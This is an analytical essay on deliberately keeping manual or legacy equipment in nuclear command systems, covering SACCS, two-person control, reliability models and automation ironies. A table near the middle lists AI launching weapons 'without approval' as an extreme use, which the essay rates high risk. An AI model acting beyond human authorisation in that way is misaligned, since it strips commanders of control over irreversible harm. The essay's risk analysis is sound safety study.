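# Deliberate De-automation as a Safety Strategy for Military Command Systems in the Age of AI

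## What de-automation means and how military command works

De-automation means deliberately keeping or restoring manual, old or disconnected equipment and procedures where more automation is available. Engineers and officials propose it for systems in which one mistake could do enormous harm, such as electricity grids, warships and, above all, the command of nuclear weapons. The choice has become more pressing as armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) for intelligence analysis, targeting and advice to commanders. Supporters think that a person, a sealed code or the lack of a network connection can stop errors that software would pass along. Critics answer that old equipment breaks, people also make mistakes, and a slow system may fail when its users need it.

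The plainest policy statement of de-automation is a civilian one, an American bill to protect energy infrastructure from cyberattacks. It followed a 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid that left more than 225,000 people without electricity. Senator Jim Risch's office (2019) said in *Risch, King Reintroduce Bill to Protect Energy Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* that the damage could have been worse if Ukraine had not run its grid with manual technology. The bill proposed to study replacing automated controls with "low-tech redundancies", so that an attacker would have to touch the equipment physically. An earlier version, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 115-246*, listed analog and nondigital controls, purpose-built controls and physical controls as candidates. The computer-security writer Geer defended the bill by comparing cascading failure to a forest fire, arguing that critical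 networks need gaps like firebreaks, which are cleared of anything that could carry the flames.

### Five forms

The word covers five measures that protect in different ways.

- Keeping an old system. A military leaves equipment in service long after newer technology has overtaken it, as the United States did with a nuclear messaging system that ran on floppy disks. Such equipment is called a legacy system.
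- Cutting network connections. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. The equipment behind the gap may be brand new.
- Requiring a human step. The machine works up to a certain point and then waits for a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites the American commitment of 2022 to keep a person involved in every step that is critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, both in preparing it and in carrying it out.
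- Requiring two people. Under two-person control no one may do a critical act, or be near a critical component, without a second qualified person who can detect a wrong act. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, describe several versions: two simultaneous movements, a code split into halves, a separate official who verifies the order, or two chains of command, one for launchers and one for warheads.
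- Returning to manual controls after an accident. A navy might take touch screens off a ship's bridge after a collision and put levers back. Here there is at least a known failure to compare against.

A state can mix these measures freely. It can put a new computer behind an air gap, connect a 1970s computer to a modern network, or require two officers to approve the output of an AI system. Evidence for one measure therefore does not support the others. For example, if an air gap keeps intruders out, that is not a reason to use floppy disks.

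### Old by design and old by neglect

American nuclear command equipment is the usual example given to show that old machines can be safe. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, told a congressional committee that the system was so old that "the cyberthreats are actually fairly minimal", as Space War reported in *Stratcom commander Nuclear triad updates essential for defense*.

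Safety was rarely the reason these systems were left to age, however. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, attributes their obsolescence to a lack of new investment after the Cold War, and Larsen (2020) writes of "more than two decades of neglect". They were also difficult to replace. *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Hyten described the architecture as "robust, resilient, and ancient" and very hard to rebuild, with parts from the 1960s that had gone through several life extensions.

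An engineer who chooses old technology on purpose can pick a simple device, stock spare parts, keep the drawings, train people on it and test it against the attack it should resist. An owner who kept old technology only because money ran out may have done none of this, and any resulting safety is an unchecked by-product. Hyten partly conceded the point at the hearing that Space War covered. He said the system had never lost contact with any part of the force, but it troubled him that he could not really explain why, because it had been built fifty years earlier along many different pathways. A later head of STRATCOM, Admiral Charles Richard, saw age as a weakness. Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM Head Tells Hill He's 'Confident' In NC3 Cybersecurity* reports that he was confident in the network's defences overall, but told senators they could hardly expect a life-extended weapon from before the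 Internet to be cyber-secure.

Old systems may also owe their protection to something other than age. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, says American nuclear command resisted cyberattack in the past because it had no Internet connection. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, adds that the danger grows where old equipment connects to new digital parts. The United States had false alarms with old machines too. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, notes that a 1982 congressional report called the computers at the North American warning centre "dangerously obsolete" after two serious false alerts in two years. But neither the failures nor the successes of a neglected machine reveal much about how a well-maintained old one would perform.

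### From sensor to weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and communications links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass orders to its forces. American NC3 comprises perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate that sustaining and modernising it from 2025 through 2034 will cost $154 billion. The public record on the American system is extensive enough to trace each step of the process.

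Warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket's plume almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), STRATCOM, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars then pick up the missiles in flight, by Knight-Boyle's account about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they came from. The warning system compares the two kinds of report because they rest on different physics, so a reflection that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor should not cause one in a radar. This is meant to avoid a common-cause failure, in which one fault or false input defeats several safeguards at once. Under enough pressure, however, a president could decide before the radar data arrives.

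At the warning centres, duty teams tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. A series of conference calls then brings in increasingly senior people and finally the president, though signs of a massive attack would bring the president in immediately.

The president alone can order nuclear use. Advisers describe the attack and the prepared options, and the president may choose one, ask for another or wait. According to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, a missile from Russia would arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of this to think, because mechanical and administrative steps take up the rest.

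To give the order, the president reads out a code from a personal card, which proves the president's identity but does not unlock anything. The Pentagon centre turns the decision into an encrypted message, reportedly of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that this could take one minute. The message travels by several routes, including satellites and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check it against sealed codes and act together to launch. Land-based missiles could leave within two minutes of the order and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either after launch.

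Lewis and Tertrais distinguish between the authority to use the weapons, which is held high in the chain of command, and the physical ability to use them, which is held low. This distinction explains much of the design. A president cannot personally fire the weapons, and the launch crew who can are not allowed to make that decision. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel differ at the top of the chain, where they lean towards collective decisions, but nearly every nuclear-armed state claims some form of two-person rule. Air defence uses a shorter chain of the same kind, from radar to operator to commander to missile, sometimes all aboard one ship.

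None of this was ever a manual system that computers are only now invading. Hays traces automation back to the air-defence network of the 1950s, which used large computers to process radar data, and to missile-warning radars that filtered their own returns. Borning thought in 1987 that nuclear forces could not do without computers, given the short warning times. Machines and people already share every link, and Hays identifies possible uses for AI along the whole chain:

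| Link | Computers | People | Possible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Separate rocket plumes and tracks from clutter | Operate and maintain the equipment | Merge data from many sensors; tell missiles from debris or reflections |
| Warning centre | Combine and display reports | Judge confidence; call conferences | Sort and rank incoming information; flag anomalies |
| Leader | Carry the conference; support planning | Advise and decide | Simulate an adversary's reaction; suggest options |
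| Order | Encrypt and transmit | Confirm identity; issue the message | Route messages around jamming; help check authenticity |
| Weapon crew | Store targets; control electronic locks | Check codes; turn keys | Monitor weapons; at the extreme, launch without approval |

Hays rates the risk of these uses from low, for predictive maintenance, to high, for launch without human authorisation. Decision-support systems in a command centre fall in the middle. They gather, rank or summarise information for a person who formally makes the decision. They leave every human step in place but shape what the humans see, so a rule that a human must decide does not by itself protect against a bad summary. American policy so far concentrates on the decision and its execution. A law for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential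 order, while STRATCOM plans to use AI to speed up human decisions. As of January 2026, Hays found no explicit American decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Lewis and Tertrais credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never dilemma. Officials call the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control. The two conflict because most devices that serve one interfere with the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who has lost the code. Giving field commanders launch authority in advance makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes it more likely that someone fires without a valid order.

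Each half has its own kind of error. A false action is acting when one should not. Borning recounts that on 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. Firing on that warning would have been a false action. A failure to act is not acting when one should. Suppose a president sends a valid order to a submarine, but the ageing aircraft that should relay it is in a hangar with a broken part, and no other route is open. The submarine never receives the order, so it does not carry it out.

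De-automation usually aims at false action. Whether it pays for that with more failures to act is the recurring dispute.

### The hazards

Six hazards can produce these errors, and they overlap.

- False warning: the system reports an attack that is not happening. In November 1979 simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live system and ten fighter aircraft took off. Borning blames an operator who connected a test tape to the wrong system, while Davis cites later disclosures that point to a software glitch. The remedies differ: one story counts against manual handling, the other against the software.
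- Unauthorised use: someone with the physical ability to use a weapon, or who has stolen that ability, acts without authority.
- Wrong information: leaders get a misleading picture of what is happening or why. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Borning relates, American headquarters in Europe heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a downed British bomber and a Russian fleet on the move. The jets were swans, and the other three reports had innocent explanations as well. With AI, an adversary might also corrupt the data from which a system learns.
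- Intrusion: an adversary gets into the system to read, alter or block what passes through it. Knight-Boyle expects this exposure to grow as modern equipment replaces old.
- Equipment failure: a part breaks. In June 1980 one faulty chip in a communications computer filled the "missiles detected" field of routine test messages with random digits. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds, largely because NORAD's own sensors showed nothing and the screens at different posts disagreed.
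- Delay: a correct warning or order arrives too late. Every added check costs some time.

How much delay matters depends more on nuclear strategy than on engineering. If missiles must leave their silos before enemy warheads land, a two-minute second opinion uses up a fifth of the ten minutes a president has to decide. Davis argues that the United States could reasonably delay its response to a surprise attack for many hours, and should stop treating launch under attack as the default. If so, slow procedures do little harm. According to the Congressional Research Service paper, defenders of prompt launch argue that having both quick and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. Anyone who agrees with them has reason to be much warier of manual steps near the top of the chain of command.

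### The test

De-automation is sound when it leaves the total risk lower than a realistic automated alternative would. The risk from each hazard is the chance of the failure multiplied by the harm it would do. The total has to include the failures that de-automation adds: worn-out parts, missed messages, and people who are slow or out of practice.

A realistic comparison sets the old system against the modern network a government would actually buy, with two kinds of sensor, authenticated messages, software that merges and ranks the data, and a president who still decides. This excludes a computer that launches missiles by itself, which is not what the United States says it plans to build, and software that never errs. The manual system should be described just as realistically, with crews at the end of a night shift and spare parts that no factory makes any more.

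Nobody has reliable figures for the chance of accidental nuclear war, so the comparison can't be reduced to a single calculation. It has to be made separately for each hazard, and the answers may well differ. For example, an air gap could be worth having against intrusion but useless against a false alarm caused by radar detecting the moon.

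## What reliability theory predicts

Engineers developed reliability theory for machines, to calculate how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail. The same calculations apply to two officers who must both approve a launch. Sociologists and psychologists have added theories about organisations and operators, which rarely yield numbers but help explain why the calculated failure rates are often too low.

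### Two approvals

Suppose an order to fire takes effect only if two officers approve it. Let p be the chance that an officer approves an order that should be refused, for instance because the warning is false. If the officers err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, the chance that both wrongly approve is p². At p = 0.01, one officer would wrongly approve one in a hundred such orders, while two would both approve one in ten thousand. This error rate, like those in the calculations that follow, is illustrative and not measured from real crews.

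Officers can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a valid order. Let q be the chance that one officer does this. With two officers, the order goes through only if neither refuses, so the chance that it fails is 1 − (1 − q)². At q = 0.01 that is 0.0199, almost double the rate for one officer.

Requiring a second officer's approval cuts wrong approvals from 100 to 1 in 10,000 false warnings, but raises failures from 100 to 199 in 10,000 valid orders. The rule prevents 99 errors of one kind and adds 99 of the other, so it would have no net benefit if the two situations were equally common and the two errors equally harmful. The case for the rule in nuclear command is that the two situations are very unequal. The United States has had several false warnings of a missile attack and no real one, and a missile cannot be called back after launch. Someone who thinks that doubt about retaliation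 invites an attack will put more weight on the 99 added failures.

Economists found the same trade-off in how organisations choose projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) assumes that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and argues that the way an organisation links its decision-makers affects how those errors add up. In a hierarchy a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one unit can approve it alone. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Two-person control is a hierarchy in this sense, even if the two officers hold the same rank. If either officer could launch alone, the probability of failing to act would fall to q² and the probability of a false action would nearly double, compared with a single officer.

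This analysis does not show that two is the right number of approvals. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, also included the cost of each extra evaluation and worked out the best size for each kind of organisation under different conditions. In a command centre, much of that cost is time. Sah (1991) makes a related point about an engineering theorem that enough unreliable components, suitably arranged, can form a completely reliable system. The result depends on having infinitely many components, but a president with ten minutes can consult only a few people.

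### Errors that reach both people

Squaring the error rate is valid only if the errors are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains why engineers find this assumption attractive. American regulators require safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, a rate far too low for laboratory tests to demonstrate. Engineers can get a number that small without further testing by multiplying the failure rates of two independent parts.

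In practice, redundant components have failed together. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it had flown through volcanic ash. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle. Its backup was identical, so both failed for the same reason within milliseconds of each other.

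To include such common-cause failures, let b be the share of each officer's errors that hit both officers at once. The chance that both wrongly approve becomes

bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term is the shared error, which the second officer cannot catch. The second is the chance that two separate mistakes coincide. Engineers call this approach the beta-factor model, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the development of such methods since the 1970s. With p = 0.01 the results are:

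| Share of errors that hit both (b) | Chance that both wrongly approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 0.8 | 0.0080 |
| 1 | 0.0100 |

Even if the officers share only one percent of their errors, the risk doubles, and at b = 0.8 the second officer stops only a fifth of the errors. Adding more officers barely helps. At b = 0.1, a third officer who is equally exposed to the shared error lowers the risk only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. The more alike two officers think, the more the pair behaves like one officer, so the rule also blocks fewer valid orders. If 80 percent of wrong refusals are shared too, the pair fails to carry out 120 valid orders in 10,000 rather than 199.

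An AI summary could make a command system less safe even if the two-person rule stays in place. Suppose one officer used to read satellite reports and the other radar reports, and a new decision-support system gives both the same summary. If the software mistakes debris for a missile, both officers start from the same mistake, and their agreement provides very little extra assurance. Suppose the summary halves each officer's error rate from 0.01 to 0.005 but raises b from 0.1 to 0.8. The chance that both wrongly approve then rises from 0.0011 to 0.0040. With b at 0.8, the summary would have to cut each officer's error rate more than sevenfold just to keep the pair as reliable as before. A good enough system might manage that, but a trial that tested officers one at a time would show the individual improvement and not the harm to the pair.

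Removing the software does not reduce b to zero, because two officers may have had the same training or be looking at the same screen. The Greenland radar that detected the rising moon in 1960 could have misled any number of people who relied on it alone. Showing the two officers different information lowers b, and a designer can do that with new equipment as well as old, for example by having one officer work from the raw sensor reports.

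### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The calculation leaves out where faults come from. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. He blamed the combination of two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another with too little slack for anyone to step in. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make matters worse because they add parts and interactions. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), his theory, now called normal accident theory, places nuclear weapons and military early warning among the systems high in both properties.

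On this view, a simple, slow, manual system should have fewer accidents, because it has fewer hidden interactions and more pauses in which someone may notice a fault. The theory gives much less support to adding a manual check to a complicated network, or to using a 1970s computer that needs a converter to exchange data with a modern one, because both add interactions.

The political scientist Todd La Porte and the organisation researcher Karlene Roberts gave the optimistic reply. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and attributed their safety to technical expertise, stable processes, close attention to small problems and a high priority on safety. They also favoured redundancy. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. *High reliability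 organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, a critic of this school, as saying that it involves no naive belief in perfect human rationality.

High-reliability theorists would expect a manual system to be as safe as the organisation that runs it. Old technology has the advantage that people have had years to learn its faults, but this helps only if they stay and pass on what they know. An organisation that has neglected its equipment has probably neglected the crew as well.

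Accident records have not settled the dispute. As Leveson and colleagues point out, a long list of near misses with nuclear weapons can show either how lucky everyone was or how well the defences held. They find faults on both sides:

- Perrow rated whole industries rather than actual designs, and the ratings fit the record badly. Airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, while refineries and mines, which Perrow rated lower, have many accidents. Perrow admitted that a rough idea of how often each industry had accidents might have influenced the ratings.
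- The high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records and then looked at what they did, which cannot show that those practices caused the records. They also watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. Nuclear command has to work on the worst day of a crisis.

On aircraft carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues say this works because the sailor can only move things towards a safe state, and doing so conflicts with no other critical goal. A launch officer's refusal also guards against false action, but it conflicts with the "always" half of the always/never problem. The carrier practice is therefore only a partial precedent for giving every launch officer a veto.

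Leveson and colleagues think both schools confuse reliability with safety. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander even though its parts worked. The landing legs gave off a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal. The software followed its specification, treated the signal as touchdown, and shut off the engines. Similarly, two officers could follow every procedure and still launch on a false warning.

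Leveson and colleagues prefer to remove hazards, cut needless complexity and decouple parts, and they rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive remedies. Their example of decoupling is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This seems to me the best theoretical argument for de-automation, but it supports simple and loosely connected systems, which need not be old or manual. Leveson and colleagues add that such designs are often less efficient and may not do the job at all.

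### When a safeguard backfires

Sagan applied Perrow's ideas to nuclear forces in the book *The Limits of Safety*. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the book's conclusion that the military did worse during the Cold War than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. Sagan attributed the problems to the limits of organisations in general rather than to incompetence. Downer cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly set off nuclear wars. The false missile counts in NORAD's test messages in June 1980 were a mild example.

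After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. An extra part can introduce a fault that disables all the others. For example, a third engine on an aircraft can catch fire, and a new guard may be working for the attackers. Guards may also make less effort because each expects someone else to cope. And people who feel protected take more risks. Leveson and colleagues find an example of this in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers accepted a cold-weather launch partly because each critical seal had a backup, but the cold caused both a seal and its backup to fail.

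A manual system is also vulnerable to all of these problems, and it may be more prone to shirking because it relies on more people. In the experiment reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching a machine caught 25 percent fewer of its failures than people working alone, unless they expected feedback on their own performance.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data existed on how strong these effects are in real forces, and that Sagan's results depended on how he assumed guards' effectiveness declines as more are added. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances of success combine independently, two guards do best, at 84 percent, and six provide no protection. Bunn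 changed only the form of the decline, so that each new guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and never falls to zero. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there.

Bunn also named ways that adding guards can improve security. Guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, which limits what a single traitor can do. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. With infiltrators, adding guards raised security at first and then lowered it. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence did not backfire by itself but left the system more fragile. The simulation assumed that hiring would outpace the ability to supervise new guards, so it is better evidence that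 Sagan's argument is internally consistent than that real guard forces behave this way. Bunn suggested varying the number of guards in exercises against mock attackers and measuring what happens. A navy or missile force could run similar tests by varying the number of approval steps.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Any comparison with automation has to include the people who still operate the automated system. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a control system's human operator may matter more as the system becomes more advanced. Designers who distrust people automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

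Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, gave several reasons why people are bad at taking over from automation. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. People also recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Someone who has been running a process by hand has a mental picture of its current state, which takes time to build, and manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who takes over suddenly has neither the recent practice nor this picture, when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

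Monitoring is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice if the alarm is broken. Bainbridge also called monitoring an impossible task when an organisation installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough, since a human then has no clear basis for deciding that the computer is wrong.

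Later writers still consider the problem unsolved. Strauch's review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, connects Bainbridge's concerns with later accidents. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats the point that unskilled supervisors would not understand what they were seeing and would be useless if they had to take over.

Bainbridge recommended changing how automation is designed and used rather than removing it. The paper's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, automatic systems that fail obviously, and directly wired displays for the most important information, with software displays for the detail. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost, and argued against building the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of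 failure were unacceptable. The studies cited in the paper are mixed on whether people perform better with manual control or automation. In one, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

Nuclear command adds a difficulty that removing automation would not solve. A plant operator who returns to manual control practises the real task every day, but a warning officer with manual equipment practises only plotting tracks and passing messages, and still spends a whole career without seeing a real attack. Exercises remain the only way to practise the hardest judgement. De-automation can preserve the routine skills that judgement draws on, which has some value, but hands-on practice alongside an automated system could preserve many of them as well.

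The case for keeping work manual is stronger when there is time. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. That favours a human check on a retaliation that could wait for hours, but counts against one on the decision to fire at a missile that will hit a ship within a minute. Bainbridge also worried that operators would take in well-presented information without thinking and learn little about the process behind it. The same concern applies to an intelligence officer who reads only AI summaries. Having the officer write some of the summaries without AI each week would be a partial de-automation and would take little effort.

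### A break-even condition

These considerations fit into one comparison between a manual system and the automated system that a government would realistically buy. For simplicity it covers only false actions and failures to act. Let:

- a be the yearly chance of a false action from machine errors that de-automation would remove, counting only errors that would get past the automated system's own checks;
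- h be the yearly chance of a false action that it would add through human error;
- s be the yearly chance that a valid order has to go out;
- u be the added chance that such an order fails, because a person wrongly refuses or bungles it, because it comes too late, or because worn equipment breaks;
- F be the harm from a false action, and K the harm from a failure to act.

De-automation lowers the total risk if

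aF > hF + suK

and breaks even when the two sides are equal. Suppose it removes a yearly chance of 0.001 of a false action from machine error and adds 0.0002 from human error. Suppose a valid order is needed with a yearly chance of 0.001, and that human error, delay and poor maintenance add 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02 to the chance that it fails, so that u is 0.08. The gain is then 0.0008 × F and the loss 0.00008 × K. De-automation wins unless a failure to act is more than ten times as harmful as a false action.

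The result depends heavily on s, and in nuclear strategy de-automation may itself change s. An adversary who learns that orders have become less likely to get through may be more willing to attack. If de-automation raised the yearly chance of a real attack by 0.0008, and the attack did as much harm as a false launch, that increase alone would cancel the gain. People who disagree about deterrence can agree on every engineering estimate and still reach opposite conclusions.

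The balance shifts further for air defence, because a warship in a war zone may well face real missiles. If s were 0.1 and the other numbers stayed the same, de-automation would lower the risk only if a false action were more than ten times as harmful as a failure to act. But a would also rise, because crowded skies bring more false alarms, and u would rise because a delay of seconds can be fatal.

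## Old computers and old weapons in nuclear forces

The break-even condition depends partly on which machine errors old equipment avoids and how many orders it loses when it breaks. Nobody has published rates for either in nuclear forces, but the public record covers one famously old message system, several failures of warning and launch-control equipment, and a group of ageing weapons that engineers knew how to make safer.

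### A message system from the 1960s

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) carries emergency action messages, which are coded orders, including orders to launch. It links STRATCOM with the land-based missile force and with bomber, tanker and reconnaissance units, and also carries routine reports on the state of those forces. In *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, the journalist Valerie Insinna compares it to an instant messenger and describes it as one of many old systems that duplicate one another.

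The U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2015), a budget request to Congress, calls SACCS the main "non-survivable" system for sending orders to nuclear forces. This means the Air Force expects to use it before enemy warheads arrive but does not count on it afterwards. Orders can also go out by other routes, so a fault in SACCS would keep forces from acting on a valid order only if those routes failed too.

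SACCS reached full operation in January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gave its age as 53 years, which would date it to 1963. Its computers are IBM Series/1 machines, a model introduced in 1976, and IBM first sold 8-inch floppy disks in 1971. Neither the computers nor the disks can therefore be as old as the system, and stories about half-century-old disks confuse the age of the programme with the age of its parts.

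The disks became famous in April 2014, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* filmed them in a launch centre in Wyoming. Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded the land-based missiles, told the programme that the older systems gave a great deal of protection against cyberattack. He added that engineers had analysed the whole network a few years earlier and found it very secure.

Ten months later, the Air Force told Congress in its 2015 budget request that some SACCS equipment had reached the end of its life and was "no longer repairable" because manufacturers had stopped making the parts. It warned that the system might stop working once the spares ran out, and asked for $5.3 million to start on a replacement. This account and the earlier one can both be true, since a computer can be hard to hack and also close to breaking down.

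GAO's 2016 criticism was mainly about money. FedTech (2016) reported that agencies had spent more than three-quarters of their 2015 technology budgets on running and maintaining existing systems, while spending on new ones had been falling for years. GAO also noted that parts for SACCS were hard to find. The Pentagon responded that old technology isolated the system from cyberattack, according to FedTech. A Pentagon spokeswoman, Lieutenant Colonel Valerie Henderson, also told public radio in an email, "This system remains in use because, in short, it still works" (NHPR, 2016).

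### What the Air Force replaced in 2019

In June 2019 the Air Force replaced the floppy disks with what Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained SACCS, called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution". In 2016, The Hill's *US nuclear emergency messaging system still uses floppy disks* had reported plans to retire the disks by 2017 and the whole system by 2020.

The Air Force kept much of the rest of the system or would not discuss it. In *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks*, PC Gamer expected the IBM computers to remain for some time. Insinna could not confirm whether the Air Force had made several other upgrades it had promised for 2017.

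| Part of SACCS | Position after June 2019 |
|---|---|
| 8-inch floppy disks | Gone; solid-state storage in their place |
| IBM Series/1 computers | Apparently still in use |
| Terminals and port processors | Upgrade due by 2017; no public confirmation |
| Software | Under constant revision by Air Force programmers |
| Connections | No IP address, by Rossi's account; recent changes to "speed or connectivity" |

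In 2019, SACCS was running partly new code on old circuits. Young programmers at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska were rewriting some of the old software, mainly the parts that missile crews and other users see. Long trouble-free service is evidence that a program is reliable only while the program stays the same, so SACCS's reputation for reliability applied mostly to its circuits.

Maintaining those circuits took rare skills. Technicians usually replace a failed part in a modern computer, but SACCS technicians repaired the part itself, and could spend hours at a microscope replacing a copper wire on a circuit board. Young airmen arrived with training in modern networks and no soldering experience, so they diagnosed faults and passed the broken parts to civilian specialists, some with more than ten years in the job. Rossi said some of the specialists could tell what was wrong from a fault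 code alone and would be very hard to replace.

The repair shop is also why equipment that was "no longer repairable" in 2015 was still running four years later. Industry could no longer repair it, but a few people at Offutt could. A system that depends on so few people may work well until several of them retire, so its failure record does not show this weakness.

### How far its age was a choice

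Rossi told Insinna that "it's the age that provides that security", and added that nobody can hack something without an IP address, the number that identifies a device on an internet-type network. These are different protections, because a new computer also has no IP address if nobody connects it to such a network. Age may help a little on its own, since few attackers can get a Series/1 to practise on, but the same scarcity means that few defenders would recognise tampering.

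U.S. Air Force budget officials thought a new system would be more secure. Eight months before Rossi's interview, they wrote in *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2019) that new equipment "mitigates cybersecurity issues" and that a replacement would keep SACCS safe against future threats. They planned by late fiscal 2023 to replace its network components with a message system the Navy had developed.

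The Air Force did some of what deliberate preservation would require, since it hired and kept specialist repairers. But it had let the supply of parts run down, and in its 2015 and 2019 requests it treated the system's age as a problem to fix. Most likely, SACCS grew old because replacing it was slow and never urgent, and officials then noticed a security benefit. Henderson's "it still works" fits this account better than Weinstein's defence does.

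The replacement fell behind again. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of the March 2024 budget request, describes work on reducing technical risk, which the 2019 schedule had ending that year. The budget line, which also covers other nuclear communications, used about $125 million from fiscal year 2016 through 2023, and its forecasts ran to 2029. In April 2026 Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara (2026), who oversees nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told a House subcommittee that the service was still rebuilding its nuclear forces, including their command and communications. He gave no date for SACCS, but his testimony is consistent with an unfinished replacement.

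The new design also removes the protection that Rossi described. The old network gives each circuit a fixed turn on a shared line, but the new one will use internet protocol, so its equipment will have IP addresses. The Air Force is setting up teams to defend it. A dedicated network with modern encryption and people monitoring it may still be safer than an obscure one that nobody can repair, but the Air Force will have to work constantly to maintain some of the security that SACCS got from its isolation.

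### The warning centre in 1979

Computers can be obsolete without being old. For example, NORAD's warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado used a computer system called the 427M during the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that NORAD had conceived the system in 1968 but did not bring it into operation until 1979.

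GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traces the problem to management and to a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They told NORAD to use the same standard computers as other commands, although these were not designed to process data as it arrived. NORAD protested the decision. The computers lacked the capacity for the work, so NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements, and programmers spent nearly a quarter of their software resources making the standard programs run fast enough. The system reached full initial service five years late.

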